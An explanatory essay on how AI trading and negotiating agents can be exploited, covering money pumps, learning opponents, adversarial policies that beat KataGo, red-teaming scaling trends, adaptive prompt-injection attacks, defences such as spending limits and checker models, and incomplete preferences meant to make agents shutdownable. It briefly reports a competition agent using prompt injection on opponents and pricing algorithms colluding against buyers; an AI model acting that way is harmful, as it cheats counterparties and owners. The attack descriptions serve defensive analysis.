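A 2% disadvantage is easy to overlook but can be expensive. Suppose a shop has $10 million in annual sales, spends $7 million on stock and makes a profit of $500,000. Its buying agent places 100,000 orders of $70 each. If a stronger seller gets an extra 2% each time, the shop pays only $1.40 more per order, but this adds up to $140,000 over the year, or 28% of its profit.

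The gap grows faster if the agent reinvests. Suppose a trading agent makes 5% each time it buys and resells goods, and puts all its money into the next purchase. After 50 rounds it has about 11.5 times its starting money. An agent that pays 2% more for the same goods has only about 4.3 times its starting money.

The second agent still more than quadrupled its money, which no victim of a money pump does. A money pump's victim would have been better off refusing every offer, but for this agent that would have been the worst choice. If an owner values a laptop at $1,000 and the agent pays $816 instead of $800, the extra $16 goes to the seller, but the owner is still $184 better off than without the laptop. The seller also can't raise the price indefinitely, because the agent should refuse to pay more than $1,000.

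An agent that overpays in this way passes the exploitability test with a tolerance of zero, like the traveller who paid for a single taxi ride it wanted. Designers who care about bargaining losses need to measure them separately, by comparing the agent's result with what an equally good negotiator would have got.

Some agents accepted deals worse than no deal. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost most often, at a rate of 7.9%. The oldest or weakest models in Liang and Xu's study agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A buyer that found such a seller could keep buying below cost until the stock ran out. These agents were told to refuse unprofitable deals, so the likely causes are bad arithmetic and failures to follow instructions, not circular preferences. Liang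 and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which would catch these contracts whatever the cause.

### Learning from an opponent who plans ahead

An agent that meets the same partner many times can learn from its results, but a partner that knows how it learns can plan around this. Computer scientists often judge learning rules by their regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by making the single best choice in every round. If the agent chooses *b*ₜ in round *t*, its opponent chooses *a*ₜ, and *u* is the agent's payoff, then its regret after *T* rounds is

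$$\text{Regret} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u(b, a_t) - u(b_t, a_t)\right]$$

A no-regret rule is one for which the average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It allows a separate replacement for each choice, such as "whenever I chose B, I should have chosen C", while leaving the other rounds alone:

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u(\pi(b_t), a_t) - u(b_t, a_t)\right]$$

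where *π* gives the replacement for each choice.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a planning opponent, the "optimiser", can get from an agent that learns in this way. They compared its winnings with the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could average by announcing a fixed policy and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild conditions, an optimiser can get about this much from any no-regret learner by sticking to the policy until the learner adapts. Against some learners, it can get more.

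The proof uses a small game that can be read as one between a supplier and a purchasing agent. Each day the supplier sends good or poor goods, and the agent can trust the delivery, audit it, or buy insurance that covers any loss. In each cell, the supplier's payoff comes first and the agent's second.

| | Trust | Audit | Insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good goods | 0, +0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Poor goods | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

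The supplier would like to send poor goods to an insured buyer. But if it announces that it will send poor goods more than half the time, the agent audits and the supplier loses 2 a day. If it does so half the time or less, it can't average more than 0, whether the agent trusts or insures, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the agent always picks the option that would have earned the most so far. The supplier sends high-quality goods for the first 500 days and poor ones for the next 500.

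| After day | Trust would have earned | Audit would have earned | Insure would have earned | Agent's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +50 | −500 | 0 | Trust |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Insure |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The supplier earns nothing for 550 days and then 2 a day for 450 days, a total of 900. The agent gains 50 while the goods are good, loses 50 before it stops trusting, and breaks even after that. No single option would have earned it more than 0, so its regret is zero. But auditing on the days when it insured would have earned it 450, so its swap regret is 450. It never audits, because auditing would have done so badly over the first 500 days.

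An agent that minimises swap regret keeps a separate record for each of its choices. When it starts to insure, it opens a new record for those days, and by the second day that record already shows that auditing would have done better. The supplier then loses 2 a day and its plan fails.

The simple rule in this example isn't itself a no-regret rule. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that any rule without randomness can do badly against some opponent. But many standard no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", which means that they choose partly at random but very rarely pick an option whose total is well behind the best. Deng and colleagues show that the supplier's plan works against all of them. They also prove that an optimiser can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if any one of these conditions holds:

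- The learner has no swap regret in the long run.
- The learner has only two options.
- The two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so that one side can gain only what the other loses.

Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for a learner to be safe in every game of this kind. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if a learner can incur a swap regret of *R*, an optimiser can earn *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value in some game. That game may be unusual, since the construction gives the optimiser 1,024 options when the learner has 10.

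These guarantees have practical gaps. Hartline describes a game in which the learner's wrong choice loses it very little but gains the optimiser a lot. Suppose each mistake costs the learner one cent and earns the optimiser $1. If the learner's average swap regret is still half a cent, the optimiser can earn 50 cents a round, although its Stackelberg value is zero. Hartline also reports that low swap regret isn't enough when the players have private information. For example, a seller can take all the gains from trade if the buyer uses a mean-based rule and values the product differently from round to round. A purchasing agent whose needs change every week is in a similar position.

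An optimiser that faces a group of learners may get less than its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners, where this happens because their choices can become correlated.

Language models don't usually run these algorithms, but their owners may do something similar. A company is close to a mean-based learner if it reviews its results every month and switches to whichever negotiating strategy has earned the most overall. A supplier can plan against this company without a copy of its agent by estimating how much each strategy would have earned, since those totals are nearly enough to predict the company's next choice.

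Researchers have also trained agents to influence how other agents learn, which they call opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two methods. A LOLA agent uses a model of how its actions will change its opponent's strategy, while an M-FOS agent learns to influence the opponent without such a model. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea to language models. In its experiments, two agents first train independently on small repeated games. One then becomes a "shaper", which can steer the other's learning just by playing against it, either to exploit it or to teach it to cooperate.

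### The cost of treating partners as enemies

How much an agent loses by assuming the other side is hostile depends on what the two sides are dividing. Once a buyer and seller have decided to trade a laptop, every dollar off the price is a dollar less for the seller, so the buyer's agent should keep its budget secret. But both sides gain only if the sale goes through, and an agent that is too suspicious or too tough may prevent the sale.

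Suppose a purchasing agent gains $20 from an honest supplier and loses $100 to a dishonest one, and 5% of suppliers are dishonest. Against the worst supplier, its best policy is to refuse every deal, which earns nothing. Trading with everyone earns 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $100 = $14 per deal on average. If a $3 check catches four out of five dishonest suppliers, the agent earns 0.95 × $20 − 0.01 × $100 − $3 = $15. With these numbers, the agent should accept some losses to fraud. It should stop trading without checks only if more than one supplier in six is dishonest. (The 5% could rise, of course, if dishonest suppliers heard that the agent was an easy target.)

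An agent that bargains hard can lose deals even when nobody is dishonest. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate as a seller but closed too few deals to earn the most overall. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate with the number of deals and made the largest total profit, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

There was a similar trade-off in the negotiation competition. Agents with warmer instructions got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, the warmer agents earned more overall. Dominant agents got better terms but created less value in total. The agent that used prompt injection ranked in the bottom 4% for its opponents' satisfaction. The most successful agent overall prepared carefully before each negotiation and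 had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting its plans. Even with these safeguards, it reached a deal 81% of the time, and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed and the top 3% for its opponents' satisfaction.

These were single encounters, so the dissatisfied opponents couldn't retaliate. In a repeated game they could. Suppose two agents each earn 3 a round if both deal fairly and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent that expects hostility and always cheats will earn 1 a round against a partner that does the same, or 100 over 100 rounds instead of 300. If each agent will punish any cheating by cheating forever after, and there is always a probability *p* of another round, fair dealing pays at least as well as cheating when

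$$\frac{3}{1-p} \ge 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which holds if *p* is at least one half.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language models would reach stable outcomes in repeated games, without treating them as expected-utility maximisers. If the agents revise their beliefs about each other sensibly and eventually respond well to what they have learned, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Agents that consider only the current round generally can't sustain outcomes that depend on future payoffs, such as fair dealing under the threat of punishment. But the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because cheating forever is also a Nash equilibrium in the fair-dealing example.

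Other agents can also reduce an agent's profits without being hostile. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market where AI traders have no private information and learn only from prices. These traders all converge on the same strategy, and as more of them use it, each one's profit falls towards zero. In this model, the most sophisticated human traders always do better than the AI traders because they also have private information. An AI trader in this position would gain more from a new source of information than from better defences against its rivals.

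Finally, agents may cooperate at a third party's expense. Hartline discusses pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level, sometimes by punishing a rival that undercuts them. No seller has to lie to the buyer's agent. The agent would usually protect itself by asking for a second quote, but that fails here because both quotes are high, so such sellers count as one opponent.

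## Stronger future models, and whether strength decides who exploits whom

A company that deploys an AI agent usually fixes the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before release. The agent's opponents keep improving, so an agent that passes every test in spring can face an opponent by autumn that didn't exist during testing.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly this can happen. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model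 to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). A company that tested its agent against the best available opponent only in March of each year would not have tested it against a model this strong until the following year.

Opponents can also improve without new weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a gain with the same model. The two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. An owner who watches only for new model releases could miss an upgrade like this.

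These scores measure general ability, though, and general ability doesn't always decide who exploits whom. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go.

### A poor player that beats a champion

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program then available to the public. They trained an adversary to beat KataGo rather than to play Go better in general, using only games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to KataGo's weights.

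The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

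So the researchers trained a second adversary against the patched version. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helps only a little. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of games. At 10 million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72%. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

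This adversary loses to amateurs. A second copy of KataGo would easily beat those amateurs, but it would win only about half its games against the first copy. The adversary is therefore a more dangerous opponent for KataGo than the copy is, even though it is a much worse player.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

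An opponent doesn't need to be stronger than an agent to exploit it, and being stronger isn't always enough. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no opponent can gain anything on average against random play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses a measure of exploitability that is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. In games where one side can gain only what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, including future ones. But nobody can compute such a strategy for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

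### Defended programs against new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The old adversary then did worse and worse, and eventually won none of 50 games against a network released in May 2023. If those games had been a random sample of all the games the network would face, one could be 95% confident that the network would lose fewer than 6% of them. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network, even though the network was now examining 128 times as many positions per move.

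*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which was to train the program on ring positions, and it had now had another year of that training. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining the defender against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

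| Defence | Positions the defender examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row shows a different attacker. The one that won 91% of its games used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. Most of the others found new versions of the ring attack. Beginners can easily learn to defend against all of these rings, but the programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general idea.

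The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker over 95% of the time. Training against known attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

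They suspect that the underlying problem is self-play, in which a program practises only against itself and may never explore certain positions. Developers still use this method. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained this way for an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This is good evidence that it plays well against people trying to win in ordinary ways. But KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone reported the ring attack, so a better test of whether the new agent can be exploited would be to train an attacker against a frozen copy of it.

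Freezing an agent makes it easier to train an attacker against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself, so its opponent kept changing. An attacker that trains against one fixed version of Solly has a much simpler problem, which a small network can solve, because the same move always has the same chance of working. Later versions of Solly were harder to exploit, but the attacker could still win about 0.25 units per round.

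### Does the same hold for language models?

Experiments with language models give strength a larger role. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to talk other models into fulfilling harmful requests, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. (This isn't trading, but a model that an opponent can talk out of its safety rules may also be easy to talk out of a minimum price.) Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was stronger than the attacker. The researchers measured strength by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores *a*, the target scores *t*, and the attacker succeeds with a share *s* of the requests, the typical relationship was

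$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right) - 0.79$$

By this formula, an attacker succeeds with 31% of requests against an equally strong target. An attacker that scores 90% succeeds with 91% of requests against a target that scores 60%. If the two swap roles, the attacker succeeds with 2% of requests.

Practice probably explains the difference from Go. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers used general methods of persuasion, with up to 25 attempts per request, and hadn't trained against a particular target. The Go adversaries had played huge numbers of games against one frozen program. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained as a specialist attacker could do much better than their formula predicts, though they point out that such specialists often do poorly against newer targets. An opponent probably needs to be about as capable as the agent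 when meeting it for the first time, but may not need to be if it can rehearse on a copy.

Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their test scores, probably because of their intensive safety training. Designers can therefore protect an agent against stronger opponents to some extent. The drawback is that some of these models also refused harmless requests.

Using a larger model as the agent helps less reliably. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied models that classify text, for example as spam. Without special training, a spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Training on examples of attacks made the models more robust, but when the attacker and the defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker's success rate rose. The attacker's advantage was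 smaller against larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that the computing power for defensive training needed to keep attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defensive training, which is a smaller share of its total training.

That trend is encouraging for developers, but it comes from comparing two sides that can both keep spending. Once a company releases an agent with fixed weights, it stops spending on that agent's training, while attackers can spend more each year. The extra cost of attacking a stronger model also depends on the method. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion made a computation-heavy attack 20 times as expensive, but a simple attack only 2.8 times as expensive. A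 weak opponent would naturally choose the simple attack.

Tests against a fixed list of attacks remain a poor guide to how well a defence resists attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. Eight months later, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) still found attack success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done very well on fixed tests.

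The best models now resist many attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attackers succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5. But the rate rose to 8.19% for the next release, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 refused fewer prompts, which explains part of the increase, but it was also easier to persuade.

### How trade differs from Go

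Tseng and colleagues chose Go because Go programs should be easy to defend. The programs are superhuman, an attacker can make only legal moves, and every training game is a contest, so training should prepare them for hostile opponents. A trading agent has to read whatever its opponents write, which gives them many more ways to attack.

Trade also lets an opponent choose when to attack. Every game of Go counts the same, but in trade a supplier could fill 50 orders of $20 honestly and then cheat on one of $50,000. The agent's record with this supplier would look excellent until that last order.

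Trade is safer than Go in other respects. KataGo has to finish the game, whereas a trading agent can usually refuse an offer or ask for help. Both sides can gain from a trade, so many capable opponents will have no reason to look for a trick. A stronger negotiator may only get a better price, which costs the agent far less than a money pump would.

KataGo's losses also come from misjudging positions, not from circular preferences, so they don't show that capable agents will have preferences that others can turn into a money pump. They do cast doubt on one step in Yudkowsky's argument, that an agent has the resources to find any flaw simple enough for people to predict. People can predict KataGo's blunder and explain it to a beginner, but KataGo still makes it. Yudkowsky could reply that his argument is about agents that have improved in a general way, perhaps by examining their own design,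 which KataGo can't do.

### Protection against an opponent of unknown ability

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the attacker's capability as the most important and least settled number in its model of attacks on the financial system. Limiting stakes or refusing to trade works without an estimate of that capability. Retesting the agent and getting help from newer models do depend on it, but they can keep the agent from falling too far behind attackers.

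**Limits on stakes.** If an agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day and its owner checks the accounts every week, no opponent can take more than $14,000 in payments between checks. This holds even for an opponent that nobody has built yet. The details matter, though:

- The limit has to cover all trading partners together, because one opponent can use many names.
- It has to count all the money that goes out, and not just what the agent records as losses. An agent that has bought a worthless token may list it as a valuable asset.
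- The payment system has to enforce it. An opponent could talk the agent out of a rule that the agent applies itself.

A payment limit makes the agent miss every good deal above it. If the agent's best supplier sells only in lots of $5,000, it has to buy elsewhere or wait for a person to approve the order. The limit also doesn't prevent losses outside the payment system. The agent could still reveal its owner's maximum price, ship goods to someone who never pays, or sign a contract that binds the owner for years.

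An agent that refuses every offer can't accept a bad one, but it also gives up all the gains from trade. A more useful agent refuses only certain kinds of action. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes automated attacks that rewrite hidden instructions until they get past whatever defence an agent uses. Filters that look for malicious text are weak against these attacks because the attacker can always adapt to the latest filter. The strongest defences in the study instead restricted where the details of each action could come from. For example, a purchasing agent might take account numbers only from its owner's list of suppliers, so a forged invoice sent by email would fail however convincing it was.

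The rule is inconvenient because an honest supplier that changes banks has to wait for payment until the owner updates the list. It also doesn't stop a listed supplier from overcharging or sending poor goods. And some owners can't let their agent refuse. If a hospital's only supplier of a drug doubles the price, the hospital may have to pay, however suspicious its agent is.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. OpenAI's two settings suggest doing the same after major changes to the software around a model. The tests should include attackers trained against the current agent. Training them takes the most resources, as the nine rounds of Go training showed.

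An owner can also retire an agent after a fixed time, before opponents have learned to exploit it. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014), a study of computer networks that keep changing their software, concluded that the defense's success depends on how long attackers need to develop an exploit compared with how long they are in contact with the system. In Go, after the equivalent of 500 days of training on one graphics chip, one of Tseng and colleagues' attackers could win over 60% of its games against a defender that examined 256 positions per move. With ten chips this training would take about 50 days, so replacing the program every month might help, but with 500 chips it would take about a day.

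Replacing an agent doesn't help if the new one shares its weakness. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but an attacker could use the same adversary as a starting point. The new agent may also be weaker than the old one in some respects. According to the figures for Claude, an owner who switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 without testing would have tripled the rate of successful attacks.

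The agent could also keep learning after release, so that opponents no longer face a fixed target, as Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go. But an opponent that understands how an agent learns can steer its learning. The supplier did this by sending good deliveries until the purchasing agent stopped checking.

The owner can keep the old agent but have a newer, trusted model check its larger deals. In Panfilov and colleagues' formula, an attacker that scores 90% succeeds with 91% of requests against an agent that scores 60%, but only 31% against a checker that also scores 90%. An attacker that has to fool both can therefore succeed with at most 31%. These percentages are for harmful requests and may not carry over to trade, but there too the attacker can't succeed more often than it would against the checker alone.

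If a newer model checks the deployed agent's decisions, the owner has to pay for the checks, wait for them, and show the newer model confidential terms. The checks add little if both models tend to miss the same problems, as happened with Seymour Cash, the AI boss in Anthropic's shop. An attacker can also practise on the checker if it is publicly available. A false delivery record may mislead both models, because the checker has only the information it receives.

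The newer model that checks the agent's decisions must also be trustworthy, but it is itself one of the stronger future models that the agent has to resist, and the older agent may be unable to tell good advice from bad. If the agent always obeys the checker, an opponent can control the agent by impersonating the checker, without having to outwit the agent.

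## Which preference structures hold up against which adversaries

Spending limits and outside checks reduce what an agent can lose, whatever its preferences are. Designers can also choose preferences that are harder for adversaries to exploit. Different departures from expected utility theory expose an agent to different adversaries, and some hardly expose it at all.

Circular preferences are the riskiest. Anyone who can supply the goods can profit from them without much skill, as the taxi firm did. Polynomial-time traders can't, but only because they trade bets rather than goods such as taxi rides.

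### Gambles in stages

An agent that violates the independence axiom can be exploited only by someone who can trade with it partway through a gamble. In the dice game based on the Allais paradox, the agent pays a cent to switch from a 10% chance of $1 million to a 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die then shows a 9, which happens one time in ten, the chances rise to 100% and 90%, and the agent pays another cent to switch back. Its average loss is 1.1 cents.

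An opponent can collect this money only by making one offer before the first die is rolled and another between the two rolls. A shop that sells sealed lottery tickets can't do that. A freight broker might be able to if a purchasing agent's contract depended first on an import permit and then on a ship arriving on time, because the broker could offer new terms both before and after the permit decision.

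The swaps are also risky for whoever offers them. Suppose the broker backs them with its own money and charges $1,000 per swap. It makes $1,100 per game on average from an agent that always swaps back. But if the agent keeps its 90% chance of $5 million, the broker owes $4.5 million on average and has only the $1 million it took in exchange. The broker loses money overall if the agent refuses to swap back more than about once in 320 times. An opponent with a copy of the agent can test how often it refuses in advance, but most people would have to guess.

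An agent that looks ahead can refuse the first swap because it knows it would later swap back. It is then stuck with the gamble it likes less, and it would pay someone to lock the switch on the gamble it prefers. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can get the gamble it prefers without paying for a lock.

### Tiny risks

No one has found a series of offers that leads an agent to a sure loss just because the agent violates the continuity axiom. The nearest thing is "quasi-exploitation", in which an agent pays a fixed price to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes.

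Take a hospital's purchasing agent that can buy a cheap batch of medicine (A) or an expensive one (B). It prefers A if both are clean, but no saving makes up for any chance of contamination (C). It therefore prefers B to a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, for every *p* below 1. Now let A⁻ be the cheap batch with $100 spent on a test that removes all risk. If B costs over $100 more than A, the agent prefers A⁻ to B, and so

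$$A \succ A^- \succ pA + (1-p)C \quad \text{for every } p < 1$$

The agent will pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of contamination, and the same $100 to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk.

The agent gets something it values each time, so this isn't a sure loss. The person most likely to profit is a seller who can find or invent an endless supply of small risks. But an agent that cares this much about contamination should ask whether the seller is lying, and whether the same $100 would prevent more contamination elsewhere, as it usually would. The owner may still be unhappy, since the agent will spend its whole budget on safety if it can. Some safety researchers want agents to violate this axiom, so the lack of a true money pump is good news for them.

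### Preferences that change with time

A time-inconsistent agent makes a plan and then, when the time comes, prefers something else. Suppose an agent values *x* dollars due in *t* days at

$$\frac{x}{1 + 0.2t}$$

Someone owes the agent $100 in 30 days, which the agent values today at $14.29. It values $110 in 31 days at $15.28, so it pays 50 cents to exchange the $100 claim for the $110 one. On day 30, it values $100 that day at $100 and $110 the next day at only $91.67, so it pays $5 to change back. It gets its $100 on the original date and is $5.50 poorer than if it hadn't traded.

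A single opponent has to wait and trade with the agent again to profit. A customer who visits once can't do this, but a supplier with a standing account or software that tracks dates can. Two traders who don't know about each other could also take the $5.50 between them, if one sold the agent the slower option at the start of the month and the other sold it the faster option at the end.

### Preferences with gaps

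Incomplete preferences deserve the most attention, because Thornley wants to build them into agents so that the agents will accept shutdown. Suppose an agent owns a painting and has no preference between keeping it and trading it for a violin. If the agent valued the two equally, it would prefer the painting plus $50 to the violin. If it still has no preference after the $50 is added, its preferences are incomplete.

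People seem to have such gaps too. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. This person prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still has no preference between pistachio and mint with chips.

There are two standard money pumps for incomplete preferences. In the single-souring pump, the opponent offers to take back the violin on slightly worse terms:

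```
Offer 1: swap the painting for the violin?
├── refuse → painting
└── accept → Offer 2: pay $50 to swap back?
             ├── refuse → violin
             └── accept → painting, minus $50
```

In the single-sweetening pump, the terms get better:

```
Offer 1: swap the painting for the violin?
├── refuse → painting
└── accept → Offer 2: receive $50 to swap back?
             ├── refuse → violin
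             └── accept → painting, plus $50
```

A short-sighted agent might look at one swap at a time and toss a coin whenever it has no preference. In the souring tree, such an agent has a one in four chance of accepting both offers and ending up with the painting and $50 less. In the sweetening tree, it has a one in two chance of keeping the painting and missing the opportunity to get an extra $50.

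These pumps are weaker than the taxi rides because nothing forces the agent to take the losing path. But a persistent opponent can still make it lose a lot of money, and another AI agent wouldn't get bored and stop, as a person might. Suppose the opponent offers the violin whenever the agent holds the painting, and offers the painting for the violin plus $50 whenever the agent holds the violin. The agent holds the violin half the time, and when it does, it accepts half the time. It loses $12.50 per offer on average, or about $12,500 over 1,000 offers.

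Thornley's Caprice Rule prevents this by forbidding an agent from choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the souring tree, an agent that has given up the painting keeps the violin rather than taking the painting back with $50 less. It has no preference between these two outcomes, so following the rule doesn't leave it with one it likes less.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent accepted the first offer, and the rule then forbade the violin because the agent preferred the painting, leaving only a third item that it liked less than the violin. By transitivity, it would also like the third item less than the painting. Everything it could get by accepting the first offer would then be worse than the painting, so an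 agent that looked ahead would have refused that offer.

The rule requires memory. If one copy of an agent swaps the painting for the violin and another copy, unaware of this, pays $50 to swap back, their owner loses $50 although neither copy has broken the rule. The copies need a shared record of what they have turned down. Without one, an opponent with several accounts could deal with a different copy each time.

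The rule also depends only on past choices, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent gets the extra $50 in the sweetening tree. An agent that keeps the painting at the first offer hasn't yet turned down anything better, so it doesn't break the rule. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to compare whole plans.

### Petersen's theorem

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that does compare whole plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may follow a plan if it passes two tests:

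1. Among the plans still open, the agent prefers none to this one. (It also drops any plan that it values exactly as much as one it has ruled out.)
2. Among the plans that pass test 1, none was acceptable at an earlier point when this one wasn't.

At the start of the souring tree, the agent rules out the plan that ends with the painting minus $50, because it could keep the painting. If it takes the violin, both remaining options pass test 1. But keeping the violin was acceptable at the start and paying to swap back wasn't, so test 2 makes it keep the violin. In the sweetening tree, keeping the painting fails test 1 at the start, because the agent could get the painting plus $50. It therefore accepts the first offer and can then choose either remaining outcome.

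| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each swap | May lose $50 | May miss $50 |
| Swap only for something better | Safe | Always misses $50 |
| Caprice Rule | Safe | May miss $50 |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Safe | Gets the violin or the extra $50 |

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. Even the coin-tossing agent meets this definition, since it could have refused. This is a much weaker standard than never accepting a series of offers that ends in a sure loss. Petersen's stronger standard is invulnerability. An invulnerable agent never takes a sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off, so it avoids the losses in the souring tree and the missed gains in the sweetening tree.

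The theorem is that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality is invulnerable under these conditions:

- The agent has no preference cycle that includes a strict preference. This rules out the traveller but is less demanding than transitivity.
- Its ranking of any two plans doesn't change as it moves through the tree.
- Where chance plays a part, the agent's plans cover every outcome, and it weighs the outcomes by their probabilities.
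- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end of the tree doesn't need this condition.

The economist Peter Hammond seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret in every decision tree of a certain kind only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

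The two results differ over whether an agent's past options may affect its choices. In Hammond's framework, an agent in the last part of a decision tree must choose as it would if that part were the whole tree. Petersen's agent doesn't, because it refuses the painting minus $50 if it could once have kept the painting, but might accept the same offer if it had started with the violin. Gustafsson considers it irrational for the past to affect preferences like this. Thornley replies that designers only need to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it clearly can.

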